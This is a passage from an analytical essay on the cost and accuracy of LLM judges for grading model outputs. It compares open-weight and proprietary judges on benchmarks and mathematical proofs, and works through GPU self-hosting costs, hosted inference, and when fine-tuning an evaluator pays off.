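Producing those examples can cost more than the grading it replaces. According to *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, labelling one collection of reasoning steps, which FARE reuses, took an estimated 17 billion tokens from a judge model. In the worked budget above, 1.7 million judgements would use the same number of tokens. If the 2,000 expert annotations for AdvancedMathBench took as long as those for Hard2Verify, they required about 5,000 hours, or $200,000 at $40 an hour. The same money would buy 1.6 million judgements from GPT-5.4, enough to repeat the budget's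 20-version test 20 times. A team can avoid these costs if it can download a suitable evaluator, but if it has to build one for a new kind of problem, it would have to grade a very large number of solutions to recover the cost.

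## Prompting an open-weight model instead

A developer who wants to avoid the faults of proprietary judges can download a strong general model and prompt it to judge, instead of using a fine-tuned evaluator. The developer can then change the rubric by editing the prompt, and no provider can withdraw the model. The objection leaves out this option because its third premise is that models strong enough to judge are proprietary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nearly matched GPT-5.5 on VerifierBench, is evidence against that premise, and several studies have compared open and proprietary judges directly.

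### Replacing GPT-4o in ExpertLongBench

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, tested models on 1,050 long professional tasks, such as summarising a court case or writing a clinical note. One model sorted the contents of each answer into a checklist, and GPT-4o decided, item by item, whether the answer matched an expert's reference. Judging eleven models this way cost about $600, even at half price. The researchers also worried about sending private material to outside servers and about unannounced changes to GPT-4o, so they had other models repeat its judgements:

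| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores, average of ten tasks | Correlation on legal statements of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.876 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Large | 0.833 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini (proprietary) | 0.821 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.809 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.780 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.652 | 0.14 |
| Three large open models, average score | 0.883 | 0.68 |
| Three small open models, majority vote | 0.819 | 0.45 |
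| All the judges, majority vote | 0.893 | 0.73 |

Qwen2.5-72B's scores correlated more closely with GPT-4o's than those of OpenAI's own smaller model did. Adding two more large models raised the correlation by only 0.007, which hardly justifies running three judges. The small models did well on easy tasks but poorly on the legal one, where the answers were long and complicated.

These figures don't show how often any of the judges was right, because Ruan and colleagues treated GPT-4o's scores as the truth. A judge that copied GPT-4o's mistakes would therefore look better than one that corrected them. If GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.8 with those of human experts, a judge that correlated at 0.876 with GPT-4o could correlate with the experts at anywhere from 0.41 to 0.99. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that scored every answer 20 points lower than GPT-4o would still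 have a correlation of 1.

In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), experts checked the verdicts of six judges on translations from English into a formal logic. An open-weight Llama model agreed most closely with the experts, and the newest proprietary models were the worst judges. GPT-5.4 scored one set of its own translations 0.634, while Llama scored the same set 0.856. If the researchers had used GPT-5.4 as the standard for evaluating the other judges, they would have rejected the best one.

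The judges in ExpertLongBench also only had to compare answers with a reference, which even very small models can sometimes do. In *ListQA* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 9,045 answers, each a list of facts, almost exactly as gpt-oss-120B did.

### Open judges on mathematical proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared open and proprietary judges on reasoning, using human marks as the standard. The judges graded 200 proofs of Olympiad problems with a reference solution in front of them. A proof passed if the human graders gave it at least six marks out of seven. The TPR and TNR below follow from Grayzel's published scores:

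| Judge | Agreement with human pass or fail | TPR | TNR | Fee per 1,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 87.5% | 91% | 86% | $1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 86.0% | 79% | 89% | $3.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 93% | 83% | $162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | 95% | 80% | $35 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 79.5% | 91% | 75% | $3.55 |
| Rejecting every proof | 71.5% | 0% | 100% | $0 |

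With either gpt-oss-120B or Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, about three-quarters of a true difference between two models would appear in their pass rates. The open model cost a hundredth as much. Its result here comes from the best of its four runs, but its average agreement of 85.1% was still high enough to rule out a deficit of more than five points against either proprietary model.

The results don't establish which open model is best. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat gpt-oss-120B on the full set of 1,000 proofs, and Gemma beat both on a separate set of 435. A developer would have to test the candidates on proofs like the ones they plan to grade.

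Grayzel also combined the three open judges. Requiring all three to accept a proof gave slightly higher agreement with the human graders than a majority vote, 87.9% against 86.3%. But the majority vote had a higher Youden's J, 0.75 against 0.71, so it is the better rule for comparing versions of a model. Unanimity is better for choosing solutions to train on, because the human graders had failed only about 15% of the proofs it accepted, compared with 26% for the majority vote.

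The reference solution probably explains much of the open models' success. When Naik and colleagues tested open models without one, the models trailed by up to about ten points and were less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

Better prompts closed much of that gap. After their error-finding prompts, Naik and colleagues built a more balanced judge from twelve calls to the same model. Five calls use a general grading prompt and seven use specialised ones, such as a prompt to check whether each theorem applies. The judge accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the price Grayzel paid for gpt-oss-120B, twelve calls would cost about two cents, still less than one reading by Gemini.

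Other comparisons favour the best proprietary models. In *ProofJudge* (2026), six judges scored two versions of each of 218 computer-checkable proofs, one that human reviewers had sent back and the revision they later accepted. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the accepted version higher 80.8% of the time, and the best open-weight judge did so 70.2% of the time at a tenth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, and the comparison tests how well judges assess a proof's quality more than its correctness, but the ten-point gap is still large enough to take seriously.

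Norman and colleagues found a similar gap on JudgeBench. Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight judge, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.720 with the correct labels, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 both had reasoning turned off.

The third premise is therefore wrong for proofs with a reference solution, at least at Olympiad level. It has more support when the judge must grade unaided, though a developer may still prefer an open judge that is slightly less accurate and far cheaper.

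### When self-hosting is cheaper

A developer who runs the judge pays for machine time instead of tokens:

cost per judgement = hourly price of the GPU / judgements per hour

gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion weights. At four bits each they take up about 60 gigabytes, so they fit on one H100, an Nvidia GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, or on its successor, the H200. In tests for Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025), one H200 running this model wrote 3,968 tokens per second while handling 128 requests at once. At 8,000 output tokens per judgement, as in the worked budget above, that is about 1,790 judgements per hour. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists an H200 at $3.62 an hour, so each judgement costs about 0.2 cents. Long replies use more of the GPU's memory, so the real cost may be somewhat higher.

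An H200 rented all month costs about $2,640. The table gives the number of judgements at which that equals the fees for other judges, using the same token counts. The price for hosted gpt-oss-120B is the one Norman and colleagues list for Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers:

| Alternative | Fee per judgement | Break-even per month | Share of the H200's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
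| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.336 | 7,900 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.125 | 21,000 | 1.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.084 | 31,000 | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, hosted | $0.0051 | 518,000 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0042 | 629,000 | 48% |

Self-hosting costs much less than using the expensive proprietary judges, even if the GPU is idle most of the time. At 10% use, a judgement costs two cents, which is a sixth of GPT-5.4's fee but four times the price of the same open model from a hosting company. A GPU can also be busy all day and still leave most of its capacity unused. When Signal65 sent one request at a time, the H200 generated only 188 tokens per second, which would raise the cost to more than four cents per judgement.

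Renting by the hour avoids most of the idle time. Grading 4,000 solutions from one version of a model would take a little over two hours and cost about $8, compared with $500 for GPT-5.4. For all 80,000 test solutions in the worked budget, self-hosting would cost about $160 and using a hosting company about $410. The $250 difference would pay for only about six hours of work at $40 an hour, and setting up and maintaining the software could easily take longer.

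The price of renting a GPU also depends heavily on the supplier. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price at $3.53 an hour. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that Google Cloud charged about $11 an hour per H100 in July. At that price, self-hosting would cost more than Fireworks at any volume, even if an H100 were as fast as an H200. Rents can also rise during a project. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for H100s in early 2026.

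Newer GPUs can be cheaper per token despite higher rents. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports a speed of 8,973 tokens per second, and SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* reports 44,489 for the newer B200. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 is therefore about five times as fast as the H100 at three and a half times the price. The test used eight times as much input as output, so these speeds mostly reflect reading. A developer who applied them to a judge that writes long reasoning would greatly underestimate its cost.

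Most university groups could afford one GPU for a few hours, but larger open models need much more hardware. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which requires a server with eight H100s. Amazon charges $47.76 an hour for such a server, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), and Google charged $88.49 in July. Renting one all month would cost roughly $35,000 to $65,000, which is realistic for a company but not for most academic groups.

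### Paying a company to host the model

Paying a hosting company to run an open-weight model is a compromise between using a proprietary service and self-hosting. The developer pays per token and needs no GPU, but can still switch hosts or download the weights if the host raises its price or drops the model.

The developer gives up some control in return. The judged material still goes to an outside company, so using a host doesn't solve the privacy problem that worried Ruan and colleagues. The host also chooses the software and can store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which may change some verdicts. Customers usually can't examine the model's internal state or require batch-invariant software.

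Services that route requests to several hosts add another source of variation. Grayzel used OpenRouter without fixing the host, and repeated the 200 judgements four times with each open model. One host handled about 93% of Gemma's requests, and Gemma's agreement with the human marks had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across runs. DeepSeek's requests went to ten hosts, and its standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ordinary randomness could explain some or all of this, since Grayzel didn't run a controlled comparison. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing one host and recording which host handled each request.

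Renting a GPU and installing the model on it avoids most of these problems. The developer then controls the weights, the software and its settings, even though the machine belongs to someone else.

### When fine-tuning is still worth it

Cheap open judges weaken the financial case for building a fine-tuned evaluator. At Fireworks' price, gpt-oss-120B costs half a cent per judgement, so that is the most a fine-tuned evaluator could save, even if it cost nothing to run. If training it required $10,000 of expert labels, it would have to make about two million judgements to recover that cost, which is as many as nearly four training runs of the size in the worked budget would use. A team that judges many millions of solutions could still save money.

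Speed is often a better reason to use a PRM. With 128 requests running at once, Signal65's H200 generated about 31 tokens per second for each, so a judgement of 8,000 tokens would take more than four minutes. Even as the only request on the GPU, it would take 43 seconds. A PRM usually needs well under a second. Over 1,000 training updates, a four-minute wait for grades in each would add about three days. Developers can hide some of the delay by generating new solutions while the judge works, but a PRM is simpler if it is accurate enough.

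Fine-tuning can also teach a model an unusual standard that general models apply badly. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well models judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. A fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters matched the average of the proprietary judges and beat every prompted open-weight judge, including much larger ones.

Giving the model a written standard is cheaper and worth trying first. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models check data extracted from papers on solar cells. They gave the models written rules on which differences mattered, for example that two names for the same chemical are equivalent but a reversed ratio is an error. In three of four model families, the smallest model with the rules beat the largest without them. The reference verdicts came from one proprietary model, so some of the improvement may come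 from matching that model's tendencies.

The rules helped models that rejected correct values because of their wording. They didn't help two models that already accepted nearly all equivalent values and mainly erred by accepting wrong ones. The same limit probably applies to judges of reasoning steps, though specialised prompts like Naik and colleagues' are worth trying before paying for labels. If the judge still accepts too many flawed solutions and experts have already marked many similar solutions, fine-tuning is a reasonable next step.
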